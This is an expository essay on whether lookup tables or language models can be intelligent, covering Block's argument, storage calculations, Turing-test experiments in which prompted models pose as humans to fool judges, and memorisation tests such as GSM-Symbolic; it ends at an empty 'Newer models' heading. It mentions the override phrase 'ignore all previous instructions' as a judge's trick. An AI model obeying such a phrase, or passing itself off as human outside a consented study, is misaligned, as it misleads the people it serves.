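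Block was arguing against a view that grew out of the Turing test. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people concluded that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. Block thought this view should not depend on a judge, because ELIZA had shown how easily a simple program can fool people. He therefore strengthened it by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of messages. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

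### Block's argument step by step

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then any machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is finite, because people type at a limited speed and the keyboard has a limited number of characters. In principle, a very large team could list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
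3. A simple machine could use this list to talk. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, prints its fourth sentence, and so on.
4. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour.
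5. The machine is not intelligent. It only matches text against a list, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. To make the replies convincing, he suggests, the team could write down what his Aunt Bertha would say.

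Block's argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine is unintelligent, which he supports with a chess story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. You credit him with brilliant play until you learn his method. Block thinks the machine's performance misleads in the same way. If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for that point in that exact conversation.

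Block thinks a program with general methods for learning and solving problems could find answers that its programmers never thought of, and he would count those as the program's own. He therefore rejects the objection that the intelligence of every program is really its programmers'. He also doesn't require a mind to work like a human one. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them up, does not count as intelligent.

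### The machine as a dialogue tree

Block noticed that his list wastes space, because it contains every sensible reply to each message when one would do. With one reply per message, the list becomes a dialogue tree. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) draws part of such a tree in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. A white circle at the top marks the judge's turn, and a line runs down from it for every message the judge could type. One of these lines, "It's so sunny today", leads to a black circle, which marks the machine's turn and has a single line out of it, "Gee, the forecast was for rain." That line leads to another white circle, again with a line for every possible message.

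A bank's chatbot has the same structure, but the bank decides what the customer can choose. In Block's tree the judge can type anything, so the authors need a branch for all of it. McDermott limits each message to 500 characters. There are 94 visible characters on the keyboard and a space, which makes

$$95^{500} \approx 7.3 \times 10^{988}$$

possible messages. Almost all of them are gibberish. McDermott therefore restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus a few invented words and punctuation marks, with at most 85 words in a message. That leaves about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$.

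For comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about $2 \times 10^{185}$ Planck volumes. A Planck volume is a cube roughly $10^{-35}$ metres across, and physicists do not expect anything smaller to be able to store information. If the whole universe were one memory device, each of these cubes would have to hold about $10^{182}$ replies just to cover the judge's first message.

The machine's own replies don't add any branches, since it has just one at each point. An hour with fifty exchanges therefore needs about

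$$(3.3 \times 10^{367})^{50} \approx 10^{18{,}376}$$

replies. McDermott prints $10^{17{,}500}$, but 367 × 50 is already 18,350, and multiplying 3.3 by itself fifty times adds another 26 zeros. The slip doesn't affect his argument. Block's own rough figure was far smaller. He assumed that English has $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ conversations. Only half of those sentences are the judge's, so a tree would need about $10^{750}$ replies. The totals depend heavily on what the judge may type, but even this one is hopelessly larger than the universe.

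### What one memory slot replaces

Much of the tree's size comes from repetition, as an example from McDermott shows. Early in the conversation, the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and asks the machine to remember it. The tree contains every possible continuation of that message, and wherever the judge later asks for the name, an author has written "Pradeep". Under "My name is Michio", the tree repeats all those continuations with only the name changed. If there are 10,000 possible names, the tree's authors must write everything that follows 10,000 times.

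To remember a name the judge gives, a dialogue tree needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for each possible name. A program with one memory slot needs only one copy, because it stores the name in the slot and prints it when the judge asks. If there are 10,000 possible names and the judge also mentions one of 10,000 home towns, the tree needs 100 million copies and the program needs a second slot. The slot also works for names that the program's author has never heard. Flight-booking chatbots use the same method to cover millions of trips with one form.

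Slots alone would not make the full tree manageable. Twenty slots, each replacing 10,000 branches, would remove 80 zeros from a number with more than 18,000. McDermott argues that nobody has found a way to remove the rest without serious research on how to represent knowledge, how grammar and meaning interact, and how people move between topics.

Such research would have to supply rules that are much shorter than the list of cases they cover and that also work for cases nobody listed. Addition is an example. Suppose the judge asks for 347 + 702. In the tree, someone has written "1049" under that question, and again at every other point where the judge might ask it. The tree needs stored answers for all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. A child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and how to carry can do all of them, and can also add two ten-digit numbers that nobody has added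 before.

Block's tree has no rules of this kind. It doesn't need them during the hour, because its programmers have already written a reply for every case, but it has no replies after that.

### How long a real table could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation in the actual universe. He estimates that written English carries about one bit of information per character, because readers can usually guess what comes next. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations the machine must be ready for, so the longest conversation it can cover, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of its storage capacity. Shieber generously allows the universe $10^{200}$ bits. The logarithm is about 670, which gives the judge 670 characters, or about 140 words, less than a minute of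 speech.

This count is lower than McDermott's because it includes only likely English. By Shieber's measure, there are about $2^{500}$, or $3 \times 10^{150}$, likely 500-character messages. A universe-sized store could hold a reply to each message, but not a reply to every pair of such messages.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits per second, so a store with one bit in every Planck volume of the universe could cover a conversation of only 36.6 seconds. A universe ten times older, with a correspondingly bigger store, would add just 0.6 seconds. Most of the store would be useless, because even at the speed of light a reply from another galaxy would arrive far too late. A store close enough to answer in time could cover about 27 seconds. Work in quantum gravity suggests that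 a region's surface area limits the information inside it, which lowers the figure to 18 seconds.

All of these stores are far beyond anything people could build. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would cover 5.6 seconds of conversation. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at "no more than a few seconds", which is closer to 5.6 seconds than to the 18 to 27 seconds that physics alone allows. All of these times are too short for a useful test.

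Block expected the objection that the machine would be too large. His main answer was that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so it doesn't matter if the machine would need an impossible amount of tape or time. Shieber accepts this and agrees that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence.

Block also tried to make the machine physically possible. He suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. Block also suggested making the task easier. The judge could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and the machine would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread things, get bored and ramble. A modest set of trees plus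 some of ELIZA's tricks might then be enough.

Block admits that such tricks only postpone the growth. They also weaken his argument, which needs a machine that is obviously unintelligent. The full table is obviously unintelligent, but a program with enough tricks to get through an hour of hard questions might not be.

### Could the table be a mind in another form?

McDermott thinks that Block's argument fails even in an imaginary world with room for the table. He asks where the table would come from. If a team of actors had imagined all the conversations, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay, and Turing's test does not allow a human helper. McDermott therefore supposes instead that scientists have written a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it is conscious. The program reads a message, works out a reply, updates what it has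 stored about the conversation and waits for the next message. A second program then rewrites the first in stages.

1. It replaces the instruction to read a message with a separate branch for every message that the judge could type.
2. Within each branch, the message is now fixed. The second program works out the reply in advance and replaces all the reasoning with an instruction to print that reply.
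3. It does the same for the next message in every branch, and continues until the hour runs out.

Optimising compilers, which make other programs run faster, routinely make small changes of this sort. Here, a series of such changes produces Block's table. The original model stored the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place. The table no longer stores that fact separately, and "Herb" appears in every branch where the judge asks for his name. The program's replies stay the same throughout, and McDermott can find no stage at which it would have stopped being intelligent. He concludes that if the model had beliefs and other mental states, the table does too.

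The lack of a clear stage is weak evidence, since losing one hair never makes a man bald and yet there are bald men. A bigger problem is that the second program can only work out the replies in advance by computing what the model would do in every conversation, which amounts to running the model. If the model thinks when it runs, the thinking happens during the rewriting and the table only stores the results. McDermott calls the rewriting mindless, but his rule against recorded actors seems to apply here too. Block's view doesn't depend on the table's origin. He says a table formed by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only look things up.

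McDermott's better point is that any program that exchanges messages for an hour passes through a series of internal states, and someone could draw all the possible series as the same kind of tree. This applies to a compact model of a mind as much as to a table, even though the table looks up its next reply while the model works it out. So a program isn't necessarily scripted just because its conversations would fit on a tree.

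### Behaviour and compression

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a form of behaviourism. His explanation is hard to accept for the hour-long conversation itself, since Block stipulates that the machine would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed.

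After the hour, the machine's behaviour does differ from a person's. Block points out that people also stop eventually. Hardly anyone could pass a ninety-year Turing test, and in principle a team could write a table that lasts a typical human lifetime. A critic could answer that people have the ability to go on indefinitely, and that only boredom, limited memory and death stop them. Block is willing to grant this, but he says that describing this ability requires talking about the mechanisms inside people, which a behaviourist can't do.

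According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that a machine should have to pass the test and also be of reasonable size. It would then need to compress its information about the world, as the rule for addition compresses a list of sums. The table would fail the size requirement. In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already suggested to Block a similar requirement, that an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth in work as steps are added.

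Block gave three answers to Dennett, and they apply to Dowe and Hájek as well.

- A limit on size or search is a condition on what happens inside the machine. Anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion that behaviour is not enough.
- The condition is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the growth for long enough, a table with some memory-saving tricks might qualify. If it has to avoid the growth completely, people might not qualify, since nobody knows that human brains do.
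- The condition is ad hoc, and someone may find another unintelligent machine that satisfies it.

Block's first answer is right, but the third is less convincing. Shieber replies that a ban on exponential storage is a precise way of saying that a system must not have memorised its answers, and memorising is what made the table seem stupid. Block's other examples of arguably unintelligent machines included a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and one that works out what you would do from a description of your psychological mechanisms. According to Shieber, Block told him in 2002 that the claim about the second went too far.

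Compression is a better sign of generality than of intelligence in one field, but it is not enough by itself to establish generality. A calculator that multiplies any two eight-digit numbers can answer about $8 \times 10^{15}$ questions with a small circuit. This is extreme compression, but the calculator is still narrow. A general reasoner needs compact rules that cover many subjects, including some that its developers did not prepare it for.

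### How strong the evidence from a conversation can be

A judge usually can't look inside a machine to see how much it has stored. Shieber proposes making the conversation so long that no machine could store a reply for every way it might go. If a machine replies sensibly for well over a minute, whatever the judge types, it can't be relying on a complete table.

A machine could still use a partial table. Covering only half of the possible conversations halves the storage needed, but that makes room for only one more bit of conversation, or about 0.06 seconds of speech. A table small enough to build covers almost none of the possible conversations, so a judge who chooses messages unpredictably will soon reach one it doesn't cover.

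Shieber puts numbers on this. Suppose that a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The judge picks $k$ of them at random and passes the machine if it does well in at least 75%. The probability that it passes by luck is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random questions. The chance of error shrinks with each round but never reaches zero. Even a machine that typed random letters could, with absurd luck, produce an hour of good conversation. A finite conversation is therefore never logical proof of a general ability, though it can be very strong evidence of one.

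The evidence is this strong only under certain conditions. The judge's questions must be a random sample of everything someone could type, but real judges don't choose questions that way, and many ask the same few things. The judge must also know that nobody arranged the questions beforehand, and someone who only reads the transcript can't know that. The machine must not have outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves.

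Shieber claims that memorised replies are no longer a reason to doubt the intelligence of a system that passes, not that passing proves intelligence. Even this requires the judge to ask unusual questions, because a system far too small to hold a complete table, such as a language model, can still have memorised answers to common questions.

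## Conversation experiments: what Turing tests show

In experiments with real judges, few of the questions are unusual, and much of the conversation is small talk.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He introduced it with a man pretending to be a woman, and asked whether judges would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the three-party form that researchers now treat as standard, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to pass as the human.

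Turing also guessed that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that this was only a forecast. The organisers of a 2014 event mistook it for a pass mark when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test.

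Experimenters now usually report a machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%. A rate well below 50% means that judges can tell the machine from the person, and a rate close to 50% means that they can't. A rate well above 50% means that judges notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a machine wins 73% of its games, someone who reversed every verdict would identify it correctly 73% of the time.

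### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,419 of these games in three studies for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

The first two studies, reported in 2025, used five-minute games. One recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and the other 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify. The judge saw the two chats side by side, chose one as the human, and gave a confidence rating and a reason. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

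The machines were ELIZA and three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen prompted each language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona and these two models because these had done best in an earlier trial of seven models and five prompts.

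| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning that chance could easily explain any shortfall. Judges who weren't trying would also produce a rate of about 50%, so the experiment included ELIZA, a weak opponent, to check that they were. Judges picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games.

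By this standard, both models passed with the persona. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.5, which beat the real people in both groups more often than chance would explain. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, which is consistent with judges guessing, but also with their identifying it slightly more often than not.

### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the other party's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked outright whether the other party was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for making a language model drop its role, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either.

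The judges' reasons were mostly about how things were said. The most common was linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a more "human" choice of words, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). Some judges said they could just tell. One of the most reliable reasons for judging someone to be human was that they didn't know something.

### What a win rate says about breadth

The most useful comparison for generality is between ELIZA and GPT-4o. ELIZA only follows a keyword script, while GPT-4o can translate, summarise, write working programs and answer questions on most school subjects. Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23% of games and GPT-4o in 21%.

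Some judges decided ELIZA was human because they thought it didn't behave like an AI. One wrote that an AI wouldn't be so rude. By the 2020s people had a firm idea of how an AI talks, and ELIZA, unlike GPT-4o, didn't fit it.

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without instructions to adopt a persona and 73% with them, although the network and the range of things it could do were the same. In an earlier two-party study by Jones, Bergen and others, where the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human, GPT-4o passed as human 77% of the time with a persona. That version is easier for the machine because the judge has no real person to compare it with, but the gap from GPT-4o's 21% without a persona in the three-party test is very large.

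A broad system may have to hide its breadth to pass as human. A judge is unlikely to believe that a model explaining tax law and organic chemistry on request is an introverted 19-year-old. Temtsin and colleagues note that the prompt in the two-party study told the model that it wasn't very knowledgeable and was bad at maths. They compare this with the chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose persona's age and nationality excused its mistakes.

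Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence, but they deny that the models won through superficial tricks. A model with a win rate above 50% must have seemed more human than most of the real people it faced, and they argue that such tricks could make a model fail but could not be enough for it to succeed. Their argument is weaker if judges decide mainly on style, because a model can then beat real people on style, who had no instructions about which kind of human to be.

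Still, a pass is some evidence of breadth. ELIZA never came close to 50%, and giving it a new personality would have required a new script. The models adopted a personality from a plain-English description and kept it up on whatever subject the judge raised. A win rate near 50% therefore rules out a simple script like ELIZA, but a low win rate is almost no evidence about what else a system can do.

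### Longer games

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Conversations were nearly three times as long as before, with a median of 22 messages. With the persona, GPT-5 and LLaMa still passed, winning 59% and 56% of their games, while ELIZA fell to 17%.

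Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result in a laboratory in New Zealand, with no time limit. The judge identified the language model GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, which lasted about 14 minutes on average. The researchers also ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, because Turing's own question was whether a machine would fool judges as often as the man does. Judges were right in 16 of these games (43%), so GPT-4-Turbo fooled them far less often than the men did.

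They suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed, but their own data give this little support. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and in the few games that ended within five minutes, every judge was right. Jones and Bergen's judges were also still often fooled when given three times as long. The model and its instructions are a likelier explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. That sounds more like the GPT-4o that lost to undergraduates than like a slangy teenager. Judges identified the person in 41% of the 15-minute games against GPT-5, so GPT-5 would have passed by Turing's own standard, with the New Zealand figure of 43% as the benchmark.

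In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to a model and asked it to write the persona, so that the performance would depend less on the researchers' skill. They then tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish.

Thirty-six people completed the game. Each typed questions that went to both another participant and the model, read the two answers together, and gave a final verdict after at least three questions. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were incorrect (44%) and 3 were undecided. This is what guessing would produce, but the sample is small, and the true accuracy among the 33 judges who decided could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The model also received the length of the human's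 answer and had to match it, which removed one clue and, Segersven and Henttonen concede, may have helped the model.

The judges' mistakes are more informative than the total. Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human a total of 23 times, and they were right twice. In one exchange, a judge asked both respondents what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, and the other said to exercise earlier and buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided the first was human because of a missing comma and a casual verb form. Judges did better when they looked for a personal history or for known weaknesses of language models.

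These games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but they were less searching than their length suggests. Every participant was also answering someone else's questions during that time, and judges asked only five questions on average.

Other formats have been harder for machines. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that in group chats with several people and several AIs, people told the humans and AIs apart with 72% accuracy. The AIs' messages were more than three times as long as the humans', which was an easy clue. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test in spoken English, the best system passed as human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers.

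### The dispute over length and judges

Critics complain partly that judges made too little effort. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) object that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct answers, and that about a quarter of their judges' verdicts were wrong even on ELIZA. Rahimov and colleagues tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two settings. In a two-minute chat with a single partner, 44% of judges identified the model when it had a humanlike prompt. In a five-minute game with a human alongside for comparison, 71% did. The second setting also had a quiz to screen out inattentive players and a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, so the study can't show which change mattered.

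In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that the jury in his test "should not be expert about machines". Temtsin and colleagues followed him and excluded anyone from the computer science and philosophy departments. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) replies that an expert on machines and an expert on intelligence are different people, and that Turing ruled out only the first. He uses Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person chats and accepts the replies, and "aggressive probing" by someone who knows what abilities to look for. He thinks language models have passed the first kind of test but not the second.

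There is little direct evidence on whether expertise helps people spot an AI. In Jones and Bergen's studies, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them, though none of the studies recruited real experts. Wide knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers at Université Paris Cité used seven language models from around mid-2025 as judges, with up to ten questions each. The models judged nearly every participant to be human, correctly identifying humans in 123 of 140 tests but catching only 3 of 49 AIs with minimal instructions to act human and none with a detailed persona.

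Defenders of the test reply that these faults lie in how people have used it. A judge may ask anything and can follow up on a weak answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. Rahimov and colleagues propose longer sessions with experienced judges, human opponents who are experts in some field, and internet access for both sides. The tasks could include building a website. A machine that did as well as its human opponents under these conditions would have shown far more than conversational skill.

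That seems right, but only if the judge is trying to measure breadth rather than catch a machine. Telling the other party to ignore its instructions may expose a language model at once, whether the model can do ten kinds of task or ten thousand. Having to pass as human also interferes with measuring breadth, because a judge who asks for a difficult proof will conclude that whichever party supplies it in four seconds is the machine.

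Turing described a version without this problem. He compared the game with an oral examination, which shows whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet says "summer's day" and not "spring day". The machine answers that a spring day wouldn't scan. The examiner can ask about poetry, then plumbing, then a newly invented game, and the machine doesn't have to pass as a person. But each examiner asks different questions, which makes it hard to compare one machine's result with another's.

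## Language models under altered questions and internal inspection

Language models learn from a large part of the text on the internet, including many exam questions with their answers, so they may do well on a test by recalling answers they have already seen. To find out whether a model works out its answers, researchers change the questions or study what happens inside the model while it answers.

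### How a language model produces a reply

Most language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of simple calculations, and turns the result back into text. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in 2023, had 70 billion parameters, the fixed numbers used in those calculations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains the process with the prompt "The cat sat on the".

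1. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".
2. It replaces each token with a long list of numbers, which at this stage is the same wherever the token appears.
3. The lists pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it, so the list for "sat" may come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. A small network then processes each list separately.
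4. From the last token's final list, the model calculates a probability for every token it knows. It might give "mat" 40%, "floor" 15% and "aardvark" almost nothing.
5. The software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

A scripted chatbot differs from a language model at every step. ELIZA checks each word against a list of keywords and ignores words that aren't on it, while a transformer represents every token as numbers and can build unfamiliar words from pieces. ELIZA keeps one phrase of the message, and a flight-booking system keeps only the values that fit its form. A transformer can use attention to draw on the whole prompt, up to a maximum length. It then calculates a reply that nobody prepared, one token at a time, whereas a scripted chatbot prints a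 sentence or template that its author wrote for the case.

Developers set the parameters by training. They give the model the start of a passage, such as "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and adjust the parameters slightly to make the real next word, "way", more probable. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. The model then continues text well but isn't yet a useful assistant, so developers usually add a second stage, in which people or other models rate its replies and developers adjust the parameters to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Developers influence what the model prints but don't write it, so they can't approve every sentence in advance as a bank can with a script.

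### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose someone gives a model a list of labeled household objects with the last label missing: kettle, zib; spoon, tog; lamp, zib; pillow, tog; toaster. "Zib" and "tog" are invented words, so the answer can't be in the training text. A capable model will continue with "zib", because only the zibs run on electricity. If the next object is a candle, it will continue with "tog".

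A language model can pick up a new skill from examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same. The examples change only the numbers the model calculates for that text, so the skill is gone once the examples are removed.

Whoever writes a language model's prompt can set up a new task in a minute, but a scripted chatbot has no equivalent. ELIZA's script doesn't contain "kettle". In its teaching mode, it could store a rule that answers "toaster" with "zib", but that rule wouldn't cover candles. A slot-filling system would need a new intent, and a developer would have to label examples and retrain it.

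The model learned about electricity in training, and the list only showed which of the distinctions it knows was relevant. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that tested whether models also pick up structure that is unlikely to be in their training text. They gave a model 60 examples that paired the numerical codes of colours with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it for names from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. Next they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their positions relative to each other. The right name was then in the top three 36% of the time. Stored pairs can't explain that result, because the rotated pairs were new,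 although the right name was still missing from the top three about two-thirds of the time.

### Reasoning before answering

A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it must answer 13 × 12 with its next token, it has one pass through its layers to find the product. If it first writes that 13 × 10 is 130 and 13 × 2 is 26, the written steps serve as working memory, and on later passes it only has to add the two results.

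At first, users got models to write out their working by asking for step-by-step answers or showing worked examples. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also trained models to do it. The model attempts many problems whose answers software can check, writing out its working each time, and the training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. These models, usually called reasoning models, can spend more steps on harder problems, notice mistakes and try another approach, whereas ELIZA does the same few operations whatever the user types.

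*Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that reasoning also makes models less sensitive to changes in a prompt, because they can first work out what a distorted question means and then work from that.

### The lookup-table hypothesis

A model could do all this and still depend mostly on stored answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part I* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) proposes treating this as the null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out. On this view, a language model is an approximate version of Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply. Millière and Buckner point out that neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of items, where there is no rule to learn. They also mention lawsuits that document GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of copyrighted text word for word.

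A rough calculation shows that the table can't be complete. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so at four characters per token, the training text contains about 8 trillion bits. The model's 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 1.1 trillion. Even with perfect compression, and with no room left for anything else, they could store only about a seventh of the text. But a seventh of that text would still contain an enormous number of exam questions.

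The more serious version of the hypothesis is that models retrieve answers to similar questions. Yetman illustrates it with an imaginary translation program that files each English word under its pairs of neighbouring letters. The word "kitty" is not on file, but it shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the program gives the French for "kitten" without having any rule of translation.

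Yetman replies that the files themselves are stored representations of features of the input, so this is a kind of representation and not an alternative to it. That may be right about the word "representation", but it doesn't settle how general such a program is. Given "moggy", another word for a cat, the program would find no shared letter pairs and fail, while a system that filed words by meaning would succeed. A model's generality therefore depends on which similarities it uses and how far from its training text they still give the right answer.

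### Contamination and altered questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because people copy and discuss popular benchmarks online, and hard to detect because a search for exact copies misses reworded ones. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 had seen solutions from the programming contest Codeforces, and that it scored much lower than reported on problems that were not in its training data.

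One remedy is to alter the question. A model that has stored only the old answer will fail when the numbers change, while one that works the answer out should do about as well as before. An early case involved psychologists' false-belief tests. In a typical test, someone puts an object in one place, another person moves it, and the question is where the first person will look. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children. It did much worse after small changes to the stories, even though they still required reasoning about a false belief.

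The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates with gaps for names and numbers. Filling each template in 50 ways gave 5,000 questions that needed the same steps as the originals. They tested 25 models.

Most models scored differently on different versions of the same questions. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. Changing names affected scores less than changing numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on typical altered ones, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that the original questions may have been in the training data. For the stronger models, such as GPT-4o, the difference was negligible.

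The researchers also made the questions longer. In one question, a 60-minute call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, for a total of \$31. A harder version adds a second price cut, and another adds a discount on large bills. Scores fell with each addition. This is weak evidence for the lookup hypothesis, because a longer problem has more places to make a mistake and people would probably do worse on it too.

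The result that attracted most attention came from adding clauses that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

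### Was the drop real?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the original and renumbered questions, leaving out the irrelevant clauses. Using a statistical method that allowed for some questions being harder than others, they found that only 8 models did significantly worse on the renumbered questions. Those questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had believed, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

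They then changed the format of the worked examples that came before each question. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four new formats. The small model Phi-2 still showed a drop when it had to answer in words, but not when it could write a short program to do the sums, which suggests that its trouble was arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues found that patterns learned from the training data were the best explanation for only two models' results.

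A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially when there are only 100 original questions. Scores dropped for 21 of 25 models, which is stronger evidence of a real effect. But all the models faced the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easier numbers, every model's score would have been pushed in the same direction. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading ones.

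### Newer models

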